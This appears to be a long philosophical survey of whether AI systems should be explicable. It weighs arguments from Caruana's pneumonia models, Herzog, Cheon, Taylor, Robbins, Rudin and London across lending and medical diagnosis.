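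Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. It records 46 facts about each patient. They fitted a type of model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still open to inspection:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the predicted probability of death, $g$ converts it to a scale on which contributions add up, and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve showing the effect of a single fact, such as age, and each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of facts. Because the terms are added together, a doctor can view each one as a graph and delete or redraw it if it makes no medical sense. The model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees.

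Asthma again seemed to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too, and they recommend further investigation. An oddly shaped graph for heart rate led them to find that the records listed the rate as zero for 91 per cent of patients, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it.

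The study strongly supports the claim that a model can be accurate on old cases while relying on a consideration that would do harm in use. It gives less support to a general duty to explain individual decisions. Nobody examined the neural networks themselves, and what they had learned was inferred, reasonably, from a different model. The people who benefited from the explanation were researchers and doctors assessing a whole model before its use, not patients asking about their own treatment. They also needed medical knowledge to see that the rule was wrong, because it did not mention intensive care. The 2015 model was both accurate and readable partly because its inputs were named facts that could each be given a curve, and a scan has no such list of facts.

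### Patients and medical knowledge

Herzog (2022), in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*, claims that explicable systems strengthen the ethical principles of medicine and help medical science to progress. He argues against the attitude that "whatever heals is right", under which a system that improves treatment needs no further defence.

The ethical benefit arises when physician and patient discuss treatment. A physician who can see the grounds for a system's recommendation can disagree with it and propose another treatment. She can also discuss it with the patient, who may prefer an option that better suits the way he lives. If the system gives only a recommendation, they can follow or ignore it, but they have little to discuss.

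In his argument about knowledge, Herzog expects explanations to carry information from medical practice back into research over the longer term, so that researchers can investigate unexpected considerations in a model. The asthma rule is an example, although it came from a readable model rather than an explanation of an opaque one. It was useless for deciding whom to admit, but it drew attention to how well intensive treatment worked. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk on the case, calls this "great news for healthcare". An opaque network could have contained the same information without anyone noticing it.

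A patient might object that she should not have to accept a less accurate diagnosis today for the sake of research that will benefit other people. *Inexplicable AI in Medicine as a Form of Epistemic Oppression* (2022) allows that inexplicable systems may bring short-term benefits, but argues that these should not outweigh the long-term advantages of medicine centred on the individual patient. It adds that such systems exclude people from knowledge, which is wrong in itself and not only because of its consequences. This is a serious charge against a company that hides what it knows about its product, but it is harder to apply to a network that nobody understands, because no one else has the knowledge the patient lacks.

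### A principle or only a means

All these arguments recommend explicability for the sake of something else, whether autonomy, justice or the avoidance of harm. Critics have concluded that it is not an ethical principle. Cortese and colleagues (2022) argue in *Should explainability be a fifth ethical principle in AI ethics?* that a principle is a general norm concerned with final ends. They reason that if explicability matters only in combination with other principles, it depends on them and is better described as an epistemic requirement for fulfilling them.

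Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2022) reach a similar conclusion by looking at radiology. They accept that opaque AI raises special problems and that patients should receive explanations, but argue that the four older principles already require those explanations, so a fifth would complicate the framework without adding an obligation. Non-maleficence and beneficence require doctors to explain their reasoning, and give developers reason to build explicable tools, because this helps people catch harmful errors. Respect for autonomy requires an honest exchange in which patients come to understand their situation and how the doctor assessed it. Justice requires that patients be able to appeal.

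Defenders of the fifth principle reply that the critics expect too much of a principle. When Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out the four principles in 1979, they presented them as mid-level, more specific than a moral theory such as utilitarianism but more general than a rule for a hospital ward. People who disagreed about moral theory could agree on them. In later editions they derived the principles from common morality instead, which makes them more general, and the critics have this version in mind. On the earlier understanding, explicability can count as a principle because it connects general moral norms with technical demands on a system. Under any plausible moral theory, professionals must understand their tools if they are to answer for the harm they do with them.

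Defenders of explicability can also cite a precedent, Joseph DeMarco's 2005 proposal to add a "mutuality principle" to bioethics. Under this principle, people should look for ways to satisfy all the basic moral values together, so that conflicts between them do not arise. It is about bioethics' four existing principles and cannot be derived from any of them. Explicability could likewise be a principle that sets the conditions under which people can apply the others.

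This reply shows that a norm can serve other norms and still be a principle, but not that explicability is such a norm. Good record-keeping and adequate training also help doctors to fulfil the four principles, and every moral theory would approve of them, yet nobody proposes adding them to the list. The appeal to agreement is also weaker than it looks, because people who would rely on careful trials deny that it is reckless to use a tool one cannot understand. In practice, Ursin, Timmermann and Steger would ask a radiologist for much the same explanations as the defenders of a fifth principle would. The two sides could differ over a case in which the four principles are fully satisfied without an explanation. The critics would say that nothing is missing, and if explicability is purely an enabling principle, its defenders should agree.

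### How much the duty weighs

Cheon treats explicability as a *prima facie* duty, which shifts the argument from the duty's status to how much it weighs against other duties. He assigns it to developers, the organisations that commission systems, and regulators, and describes cases in which other duties outweigh it. A very accurate but inscrutable diagnostic system may be justified because diagnostic errors have severe consequences. In an emergency there may be no time for a detailed explanation. A full account of a hiring decision could reveal sensitive information about an applicant. In each case he requires good reasons for setting the duty aside, and he holds that the legitimacy of any trade-off depends on whether the people the system affects accept or consent to it.

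Cheon's example of a conflict with fairness is less convincing. He worries that simple, interpretable models may rely on variables that stand in for race or gender. But such a model is unfair because of the variables it uses, and its interpretability would let people discover that. There is also a risk of double counting. If explicability matters because it serves autonomy and justice, then anyone who weighs it against accuracy is already weighing those two values, and should not count explicability as a separate consideration alongside them.

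Cheon holds that the duty serves both the autonomy of decision-makers, who need to judge whether to accept a system's recommendation, and the warranted trust of decision-subjects. He distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, since a company could increase people's trust in a bad system by offering soothing explanations. He adopts the philosopher Karen Jones's definition, on which a person is trustworthy if she is competent in the relevant domain and treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to do what they are counting on her to do. A lending model might be competent but cannot respond to anyone's reliance on it, so Cheon applies the definition to the model together with the people and institutions around it. The applicant counts on them to be fair as well as accurate, and Cheon argues that nobody can tell whether they are while the basis of the decisions remains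 hidden.

Cheon himself limits this argument. If nobody knows how a pill works, but trials have proved it safe and effective and people know when to take it, he sees no need for an explanation. He thinks lending differs because due process is crucial there and a reliable result is not enough. That is plausible for loans, parole and hiring, where people object to being judged on the wrong grounds even when the outcome is correct, but much less so for diagnosis, where most patients care mainly about whether the result is right. Cheon's argument therefore supports a weaker duty to explain in medicine than Herzog's arguments do.

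### Whether there is a right

A duty that other duties can outweigh is weaker than a right that the applicant can assert against the bank. Taylor accepts much of the case for explanation. She thinks explanations would help people to judge whether decisions are fair, protect their autonomy, and see whether a system is likely to do wider social harm. But she argues that people have a right to explanations only if these benefits justify the burden of providing them, and she doubts that they do.

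Taylor starts from the idea that one can at least partly explain an event by identifying a difference-maker, a factor without which it would not have happened. Suppose an applicant would have received a mortgage if her borrowing history had been longer. From this she learns what to change, but not whether the lender treated her fairly, because that depends on why borrowing history counts. A long history might indicate that a person uses credit responsibly, or it might only be correlated with being well off. To judge the decision, she needs what Taylor calls a reason explanation, an account of the motivation and justification for using that factor.

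This demand may be impossible to meet. For complex systems, it may be that nobody can identify the factors that reliably make a difference to a decision, and it doesn't help an applicant if only an ideal observer could. A system also has no reasons of its own to give. Taylor compares asking it for them to asking a cloud why it rained on you. The company may have reasons, but it often keeps them hidden. Even without these obstacles, a right to explanation would expose institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced, so the case for it would have to be very strong.

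The point about reasons is the weakest of these. The bank's analysts could compare borrowers of similar wealth but different borrowing histories to study whether history matters because of responsible habits or because of wealth. The bank could also explain why it lets the model use borrowing history. Neither answer attributes reasons to the model. Vredenburgh also asks for a lighter burden than Taylor supposes a right would impose. A bank that only had to provide its general rules and a free adviser would not have to reconstruct each decision. The two are partly discussing different rights, and the affordable one would give the applicant less information about her own case.

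Other philosophers attack the foundation of Vredenburgh's argument. They reason that an explanation can serve self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth about the decision, and verifiable, meaning that someone independent can check it. Both are easy to achieve when the decision-maker has fixed the criteria in advance, but much harder in what these critics call open-ended environments, where people have to discover the right criteria. A company hiring someone to lead a new kind of project may not be able to list beforehand what would make a candidate suitable. If it commits to a list so that rejected candidates can check the result, it may choose worse people. The critics find this conflict between explanation and accuracy in human decisions as well as automated ones. It is a real difficulty for a right that covers every important decision, but it affects some decisions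 more than others. A bank can state in advance that it will compare debts with income, and it may be reasonable to ask it to give up a little accuracy so that people can check what it did.

Taylor proposes looking at outcomes instead of asking for reasons. If a system consistently favours the rich or hampers social mobility, that is enough to object to, whatever goes on inside it. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's definition of misogyny, which is based on what women face rather than what misogynists feel. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well information about outcomes would protect individual autonomy. For example, statistics on thousands of loans might show the loan applicant that the bank turns down too many people from her neighbourhood, and she could use them to press for a change, but they would not tell her that the bank had recorded her debts wrongly.

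## The case that the requirement is misdirected

Robbins agrees that a bank must be able to explain why it refused a loan, and that it should not leave the refusal to a model nobody can follow. He still rejects the principle that AI be explicable. His argument runs as follows:

1. People must explain decisions that can harm someone, and need not explain harmless ones.
2. The need for an explanation therefore belongs to the decision, whoever or whatever makes it.
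3. Machine learning has many uses in which the decisions carry little risk of harm.
4. A principle requiring all AI to be explicable would keep opaque models out of those uses, and lose their benefits for no moral gain.
5. Where a decision does need an explanation, the explanation helps only a person who already knows which considerations are acceptable.
6. Anyone who knows that can write the considerations into an ordinary program, whose reasons are plain from its code.
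7. Where people need explanations, then, they do not need machine learning.

The last three steps, which he calls a catch-22 after Joseph Heller's novel, are the most original part of the argument and also the weakest. In the novel, an airman can get out of combat missions only if he is insane, but asking to get out proves that he is sane.

### Decisions and decision-makers

Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision rather than on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but when she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why, he lets it go because nobody gets hurt. It would be odd to conclude that children in general must be explicable, and Robbins thinks the drafters of AI principles have made a similar mistake. He thinks they partly concede this when they limit a principle to decisions that significantly affect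 people. Somebody then has to specify which decisions those are, and the resulting list would apply to human decision-makers too.

This objection is stronger against the Public Voice, which claims a right to know the basis of any AI decision, than against Floridi and colleagues, whose recommendation covers only socially significant decisions. There is also a reason to single out AI. In *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, Adams (2023) answers the complaint that doctors' decisions may be as inexplicable as a model's. He argues that people can explain human decisions by the social environment in which they arise. A loan officer, for example, has had training, follows a manual and answers to a manager, so an outsider can work out much of why she refuses people even if she explains herself badly. A neural network has no such background. The need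 for an explanation may come from the refusal itself, as Robbins says, but meeting that need takes far more work when the decision comes from an opaque model. Robbins could accept this, since he thinks people started asking for explicability only because of opaque methods.

### Low-risk uses

AlphaGo is the clearest low-risk case. It beat the champion Ke Jie without explaining any of its moves, and a bad move could only have lost it the game. Robbins also describes software that flags suspicious card payments. The bank locks the card until the customer confirms the payment, so a false alarm is annoying but the customer can correct it. Robbins thinks all that matters is whether the software works better than other methods. *AI and explainability, a non-problem?*, a blog post from the Norwegian university OsloMet, adds the example of machine translation, where readers need a good translation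 and not an explanation of each word choice.

Robbins's most ambitious example is an algorithm that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator if the caller's voice pattern suggests a cardiac arrest. It detected cardiac arrests with 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins claims that it cannot cause harm, because if it misses a case, the operator is no worse off than without it. But in a footnote he reports the philosopher Seumas Miller's worry that operators might stop suspecting a heart attack unless the algorithm reports one. If the algorithm then missed a case, a patient could die whom an unaided operator would have saved. Robbins concedes that it would be incredibly difficult to show that an algorithm carries no risk, and accepts low risk instead.

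An emergency call does not seem low risk. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says an explanation is unnecessary if an unacceptable result has no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system well enough to trust its decisions. AlphaGo meets the first condition, but the emergency algorithm could meet only the second, which relies on tested performance. According to the textbook, there is also almost always someone who needs an explanation. Most people don't need to know how a post office sorts letters, but the developer of the sorting system does.

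In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) calls this part of the argument uncontroversial, since the more careful defenders of explicability usually have high-stakes cases such as diagnosis in mind. The harder cases are those where people disagree about whether a decision is serious enough to need an explanation. OsloMet notes that moving attention from AI to decisions does not settle these cases.

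### Testing the catch

Robbins imagines that developers spend millions on a loan model that is as powerful as the opaque original and can explain its decisions. It rejects one applicant because he is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. It accepts another because she has little debt relative to her savings and a high income relative to her rent. A reviewer can overrule the first decision and approve the second, but only because she already knows that height and skin colour are irrelevant and that debt and rent matter. Robbins argues that, with this knowledge, the bank could have written a program that used debt, savings, income and rent instead of spending millions on the model.

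OsloMet's sympathetic summary makes the last step look easier than it is by turning the acceptable consideration into a rule, "if debt-to-income ratio exceeds 2, reject loan, otherwise accept". The reviewer knew that debt counts against an applicant, but she could not work out from that how much debt is too much, or what to do about someone with heavy debts and large savings.

The gap between a list of considerations and a rule is enormous. Suppose the bank agrees on ten acceptable considerations and records each as a yes or a no. Every applicant then has one of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible profiles. A rule must say "accept" or "refuse" for each profile, so the number of possible rules is

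$$2^{1024} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{308}.$$

Robbins could reply that the bank also knows which way each consideration on the list points. No sensible rule would turn an applicant down for having one more point in her favour. That condition eliminates most of the rules, but leaves far too many to choose between by inspection. Some of the remaining rules accept everyone with six or more points in their favour and refuse everyone with four or fewer. There are 252 profiles with exactly five, and a rule can accept or refuse each of those without ever penalising an extra point. More than $2^{252}$ rules, or about $7 \times 10^{75}$, therefore meet the condition.

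Developers who know which considerations are acceptable know which inputs to use, but they still have to decide how to weight them. The bank could give every consideration equal weight and accept anyone with six points, which would be easy to explain and might work tolerably well. But its records of past loans contain evidence about which rules predict repayment better, and using that evidence to set the weights is machine learning.

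Buijsman objects to the same step for a different reason. People are very good at identifying cats, and at telling whether someone else has identified one on the right basis, but they can't write down general rules for doing so. They can also judge whether a driver acted for good reasons without being able to fully describe how to drive. Researchers turned to machine learning because such rules were hard to formulate. He concludes that being able to evaluate an explanation does not imply being able to write a rule-based program. His examples involve skills that people cannot put into words, while the counting argument applies even when every consideration has a name.

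A reviewer may also recognise a bad consideration without having a list of good ones. The judge in Robbins's courtroom example can reject a label based on skin colour without a complete theory of what makes people dangerous. A head teacher who could never list everything that makes a good teacher still knows that a candidate's race is irrelevant.

Restricting the program to approved considerations might not have prevented the mistake in the pneumonia case, because asthma would appear on any doctor's list of acceptable considerations for a patient with pneumonia. The mistake was that the model counted asthma in the patient's favour. Adams remarks that someone with some knowledge of the respiratory system could easily see that something was wrong. The explanation was therefore useful even though that knowledge would not have enabled a doctor to write an accurate model of the risk of death.

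### What Robbins can answer

Robbins's best reply is that rejecting some explanations is much easier than approving one. He imagines a diagnostic model that relies on a very specific eye colour. The doctor does not know whether this is a discovery or an accident of the data, so she cannot use the explanation to justify the diagnosis. Researchers could test whether the eye colour really goes with the disease. If it does, doctors have learned something, and they or an ordinary program can use it in later diagnoses. Robbins says that the explanation has then added to knowledge without justifying the decision about the doctor's current patient. He would say the same about a program that explained each brushstroke of a modern painting. The explanations might interest a painter, but they would give nobody grounds to reject a stroke.

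His later work offers a second reply. Developers will usually keep race out of a model's inputs, but the model may learn a stand-in for it, such as an address, a name or a combination of features that nobody knows is correlated with race. A reviewer can look out for the stand-ins she knows about, but people use complex models to find patterns they would not have found themselves. Suppose a lending model marks down applicants who have a year's gap in employment followed by part-time hours. Employment history and hours worked both look relevant to a loan, so a reviewer might approve an explanation that mentioned them without noticing that together they pick out many women who have recently had a child.

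This is a serious difficulty, but it also arises with rules written by hand, since an employee could combine the same two facts in good faith. Other people can at least read the combination in a written rule and investigate whom it affects, and the bank can compare refusal rates for men and women under either kind of system. The reply therefore supports a narrower claim than the original catch. Explaining an opaque model can expose some bad decisions, but a decision can still be bad when its explanation looks acceptable.

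### Outputs that someone can check

In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) divides outputs by whether anyone can verify them without knowing how the model reached them, and he no longer relies on the catch. If software reports a cat in a photograph, a person can look. If it classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can confirm or refute it. In a game, a clear win or loss helps show whether the moves that led to it were good. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move with an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Observers found it strange at first, but the rest of the game vindicated it.

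Other outputs have no such test. A hiring program may pick out the best candidate, but committees reasonably disagree about what makes a candidate good, including whether to count the h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work. Even if the person they hire does very well, another candidate might have done better. Robbins calls these outputs "ideals" and includes loan decisions among them. He treats text and images from generative AI separately. People can check the factual claims in a generated text, but the text as a whole succeeds if it serves the user's purpose, and he thinks the considerations that produced it don't matter.

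He then asks what ethical benefit an explanation would add, such as more control for the user or more safety. A doctor who can order a biopsy already has control over the diagnosis, and learning that the model responded to a certain edge pattern gives her no more. The edge pattern might interest a cancer researcher, and an explained chess move can teach a player something, but these are gains in knowledge rather than ethical ones. For ideals, an explanation would have ethical value, because the considerations are what people need to evaluate. Members of a hiring committee, for example, have to defend their criteria to one another rather than just point to them.

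Robbins doubts that post-hoc methods can meet this need. The most popular ones score each input by its importance to the output. He compares this to asking an outside committee to guess what the hiring committee considered, given only the applications and the result. He also argues that learned patterns often have no equivalent in human language, and that nobody can check a translation from a language nobody knows. He concludes that explainable AI offers no ethical value, because explanations are unnecessary when outputs can be verified and unavailable when they can't. But that conclusion depends on how good the methods are. A method that revealed that a refusal was based on the applicant's postcode would have ethical value by his own account of what ideals require.

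The first half of the argument also has problems, because doctors who can check an output may not do so in time. They biopsy a mole that the algorithm classifies as malignant, but they may well leave alone one that it classifies as harmless, and discover the mistake only once the cancer has grown. Robbins reports that one such algorithm performed poorly on dark skin. He rightly says that this is a fault in the algorithm's performance and that the algorithm was not using skin colour as a consideration. But routine biopsies would be slow to reveal the fault, since the missed cancers would be among the moles that nobody tested. Testing the algorithm separately on patients with dark skin would do more good than explaining its outputs. Late checks weaken the claim that doctors are in control, but explanations would not necessarily restore that control.

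With loans, the bank observes only one side. It finds out whether the people it accepted repay, so it can estimate

$$P(\text{repays} \mid \text{accepted}),$$

but its ordinary records contain nothing from which to estimate $P(\text{repays} \mid \text{refused})$. Robbins is right that nobody can verify a refusal, but a refused loan differs from a rejected job candidate. People disagree about what makes a candidate the best, while nobody disagrees about what it is to repay a loan. The bank is missing an observation, and it could obtain some. Suppose it picks 200 applicants at random from those its model would refuse, lends to them anyway, and 150 repay. That would not show that the refusals were mistakes, because a bank may lose money unless well over nine in ten borrowers repay. It would, however, give the bank an error rate for refusals as a group. No experiment of this kind would tell a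 hiring committee what to value.

Even this check would not answer the woman who wants to know whether her postcode counted against her. Robbins earlier objected to an algorithm that flagged a dangerous criminal because of race. Its output was correct, so his objection was to its grounds. His later argument does not allow for that objection if people can confirm how dangerous someone is. Facial recognition raises a similar problem. Robbins says it needs no explanation if someone can look at the person's face or check an identity card. But the person has to stop and show the card, and if the software mostly picks out members of one ethnic group, that group bears the burden of the checks.

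Checkability therefore matters less than he suggests. Few patients feel wronged because a model used an odd feature to find a real cancer, but people do feel wronged by a criminal sentence or a refusal based on their race, even when the outcome is correct. Where the grounds of a decision can wrong someone, verifying the result answers only part of the complaint.

### Avoiding opaque models

Robbins proposes keeping opaque models away from decisions that need explanations. In 2019 he would have allowed such decisions to be automated only with hand-written considerations. In 2025 he recommends avoiding black-box models "whenever interpretability is a requirement", which leaves room for models trained on data that people can still read. His example is a small decision tree that approves loans for anyone who earns more than 5,000 euros a month, or more than 3,000 with no debt, and rejects everyone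 else. He calls it clearly problematic as a lending policy, but anybody can trace how it reached a result.

This brings him close to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* is the best-known case for interpretable models. As *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good* summarises her position, developers should build an inherently interpretable model instead of using explainable AI, which means building a second model to explain a black box. The bank would still learn its rule from past loans, but would consider only models that people can follow. This avoids the catch because reviewers use what they know about acceptable considerations to inspect the model, and the data supply the weights they do not know. Caruana and colleagues took this approach with their later pneumonia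 model.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) proposes a less restrictive remedy. Buijsman requires that people be able to explain the final decision, and argues that they can sometimes do so without reference to an opaque system that helped them reach it. He would avoid uses in which AI largely replaces the decision-maker and leaves a person to check outputs. A bank might, for example, use an opaque model to find applications with missing or inconsistent documents, and have an officer decide each case on debts and income. She could then explain a refusal herself. This works only if the model has not steered her towards the refusal in ways her explanation leaves out, and a busy officer could easily look harder for faults in the files the model had marked.

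### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

Many people object that an interpretable model will be less accurate, and errors in loan decisions or diagnoses can harm people. In 2019 Robbins took it as widely accepted that explainability and power conflict. Buijsman reports that the evidence is less clear, citing four studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear inverse relation between measures of explainability and accuracy. These studies are evidence against a general trade-off, but the loss of accuracy could still be substantial on a particular task. The results also depend on how each study measures explainability, which is harder to measure than accuracy.

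The pneumonia research shows that the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model depends on which one is chosen. In the original project, logistic regression did much worse than neural networks. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible model that they could still read, and it slightly outscored random forests, an opaque method. They did not test a modern deep network, though, and one dataset cannot establish whether interpretable models match opaque ones across medicine.

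Rudin's claim that developers need not sacrifice accuracy is strongest for tables of named facts, such as the pneumonia records or a bank's loan files, and weaker for images and recorded speech, where deep neural networks produced the great advances. Robbins gives the example of a network that learned to read handwritten numbers in 1989. People write numbers in so many ways that nobody could write down rules for recognizing them, and a separate curve for every pixel would not have helped.

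*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review, describes image models that present explicit prototypes as part of their computation, so that a doctor can see which typical examples a new scan resembles. These models are easier to follow than an ordinary deep network but harder to follow than a short decision tree, because a doctor may still have to guess how the scan resembles the prototype.

Robbins and Rudin's argument is strongest for loan decisions, where the applicant needs it. A bank's records are a table of named facts, and an interpretable model may well predict repayment about as accurately as an opaque one. The bank should have to show that an interpretable model is really less accurate before it uses accuracy to justify an opaque one. The argument is much weaker for identifying malignant moles from photographs. Robbins says that dermatologists themselves find it difficult to describe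 what a malignant mole looks like, beyond rules of thumb about size, colour and shape. He accepts an opaque classifier for that task because, he says, it outperforms dermatologists.

Accuracy on old records can also make an opaque model look better than it is, as it would have for a network that had learned the asthma pattern. Comparing an interpretable model with an opaque one on test data alone leaves out the errors that people would have found and corrected by reading the interpretable model.

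### Interpretable models and their users

Replacing an opaque model with an interpretable one does not automatically give users an explanation. Herzog's *On the risk of confusing interpretability with explicability* (2021) warns that interpretable approaches lack tools to make them intelligible to the people who use them. Developers of explanation methods for black boxes, by contrast, have produced attractive and partly standardised software. A hospital might therefore find an opaque product with a clear display easier to understand than an interpretable one that comes with pages of equations. Herzog calls for research on tools that would make interpretable models explicable in practice.

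Size is part of the problem. Robbins says that a realistic decision tree for loans would need many more if-then statements than his example, but that one could still explain any output by tracing its route through the tree. A developer could do this, but a loan officer with a queue of applicants may not manage it, and the applicant will not have the tree.

Even a correct trace can mislead. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) argue that interpretable models must themselves be explained, and a small tree shows why. Suppose the bank's tree first checks whether an applicant has been in her job for two years. If she has, the tree refuses her only when her debt payments exceed 40 per cent of her income. If she hasn't, it also refuses her when she has no savings. An applicant with one year in her job and debt payments at 45 per cent follows the route "less than two years in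 the job, debt above 40 per cent, refuse". If the officer copies that route into a letter, the applicant may wait a year and apply again. But the tree would refuse her for her debt however long she had been in the job, so the officer needs to know which steps made a difference before writing the letter.

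## The case for relying on tested performance

An officer can trace a small decision tree correctly and still send the applicant a misleading letter, so good explanations take work even when the model is simple. Some philosophers would put that effort into testing instead and allow the use of an opaque system once careful trials support it. They developed this view mainly for medicine, where patients can die because a tool is less accurate.

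### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for this view in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although nobody is sure why it works. London thinks medicine has suffered more from trusting treatments because there was a plausible theory of why they should work. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed this was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial early because participants taking high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were getting more cancer, and dying more often, than the control group.

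London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, evidence that something works is often more reliable than the theory of why it works. A less accurate model misses more diseases and sends more healthy people for needless tests, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote this phrase to dispute it in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They also cite a study of two citizens' juries, whose members were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other settings.

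London wants regulators to approve a system for specified uses, as they do with drugs, and developers to test it on several datasets and find the conditions in which it fails. He does not consider a good score on old records sufficient, so before doctors rely on the system, a prospective trial should compare it with standard care and measure what happens to patients. Hospitals should then keep auditing it, because the conditions in which a model is used change in ways that a drug's usually don't. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner or start treating a different population.

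He applies the same standard to the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk. He argues that the mistake would have been to use the model to decide who needed care, because nobody had validated it for that task. He adds that interpretability can mislead, because people who can see an association in a model may mistake it for a cause.

London's rule would have kept the model from being used for admissions, but only if someone had noticed the difference between the two tasks. The researchers noticed because they could read the asthma rule. A prospective trial would also have exposed the problem, but by sending asthmatics home and recording how many died. Reading a model can therefore find some faults more cheaply and safely than testing it on patients. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues more generally that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, which they can often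 reach in other ways. A bank, for example, can check for discrimination by comparing refusal rates. But as in the asthma case, the other ways may cost more or work only after the model has done harm.

### Trust in a reliable process

Even if a system has done well so far, a doctor needs some reason to believe its next output. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, find this reason in computational reliabilism, a theory that Durán and Nico Formanek had proposed for computer simulations. On this theory, people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. A run of good results could be luck, so the theory compares two cases:

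$$P(\text{next results trustworthy} \mid \text{reliable process}) \;>\; P(\text{next results trustworthy} \mid \text{unreliable process, lucky so far})$$

To show that they are in the first case, the developers of a system that calculates chemotherapy doses would draw on four kinds of evidence. They would check its outputs against known solutions and experimental data, and test its robustness by checking whether a result depends on some artificial feature of the model. They would also look at the record of successful and failed implementations and ask experts to judge the system.

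Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can provide this justification. Suppose a second program displays the factors that supposedly drove the dose calculation. The doctor then needs a reason to trust the second program, which may itself be opaque and may leave out relevant variables. This objection works against elaborate explanation methods, but a short decision tree that approximates the dosing system is not opaque. The doctor doesn't know how closely the tree matches the system, but someone can test that by running both on the same patients. If testing can justify trust in an opaque model, it can also justify trust in a method for explaining one.

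Being justified in believing an algorithm's prediction does not settle what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Even if two doctors trust the prediction completely, one may give antibiotics at once to be safe, while the other, also to be safe, waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of the case for reliabilism compelling but still see reasons for fear, and the first they give is this gap between justified belief and justified action.

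Reliability is also hard to judge without an account of how people built and tested the system. Programmers can compare a simulation with known solutions to the equations it is meant to solve. A learned model has no such equations, so its developers compare its outputs with labels, and the value of that comparison depends on where the labels came from. In one study, a deep-learning system graded retinal images for diabetic eye disease better than two trained graders. But the study treated retinal specialists' grades as the correct answers, so the result measures agreement with specialists rather than with the state of the patient's eye. Testers must also know that the training data did not include the patients in the test.

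Durán and Jongsma partly concede the point by proposing transparency as an additional sign of reliability. They call it necessary but not sufficient, which fits badly with their claim that reliabilism does not require transparency. The conflict disappears if the necessary kind of transparency concerns how people built and tested the system, but a hospital could have all of that information and still be unable to explain any particular dose. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma list the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency among their commentators' most prominent worries.

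### Envelopment

*AI and the path to envelopment* (Robbins, 2019) sets out what people would need to know about a system whose reasoning they cannot follow. In robotics, a robot's envelope is the space it can reach. Robbins takes the broader idea from Floridi, who observed that simple machines succeed when people build a suitable environment around them. A dishwasher works well because it is a closed box, whereas a humanoid robot at the sink would keep meeting new situations and might scrub a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate.

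To envelop a system, people need to know its training data, its possible inputs and outputs, its function, and the boundaries within which it operates. A program that classifies moles is easy to envelop. It takes a picture of a mole and returns "malignant" or "not malignant", and if its developers trained it mostly on fair skin, a clinic that knows this can avoid using it on dark skin. A robot that triaged emergency patients by looking at them and talking to them could not be enveloped, because nobody could anticipate the situations it might meet. Unlimited inputs can be acceptable if the outputs are harmless. AlphaGo, for example, can only make a legal move in Go, whatever input it receives.

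Robbins admits that an enveloped machine may perform its task very badly. Envelopment therefore complements testing, because testers can learn from it what the system is for and where to try it. It also gives users information they can act on, which a single accuracy figure does not.

A lending model is easy to envelop because its inputs are the facts on a form, its output is acceptance or refusal, and its training data are the bank's old loans. Robbins still wants the bank to explain its refusals, so envelopment is not enough for every decision. Envelopment protects people from machines that behave unexpectedly, but a model that refuses someone because of her postcode may be doing exactly what the bank should expect from its data.

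### The double standard

Defenders of tested performance also argue that rejecting a more accurate model because it cannot explain itself holds it to a standard that people do not meet. John Zerilli and his co-authors wrote in 2019, in a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote, that people are often mistaken about their real motives and hide this by inventing reasons afterwards. A loan officer might sincerely attribute a decision to an applicant's debts when the real reason was the applicant's accent, yet banks still let loan officers make these decisions.

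Medicine offers many such comparisons. Doctors often adjust treatments for patients who are older or sicker than those in the clinical trials, and may be unable to say exactly what guided them. London adds in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to diagnose and predict, and underestimate statistical methods that often do better. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors remain responsible for how they use MRI scanners, even though they don't fully understand how the machines work.

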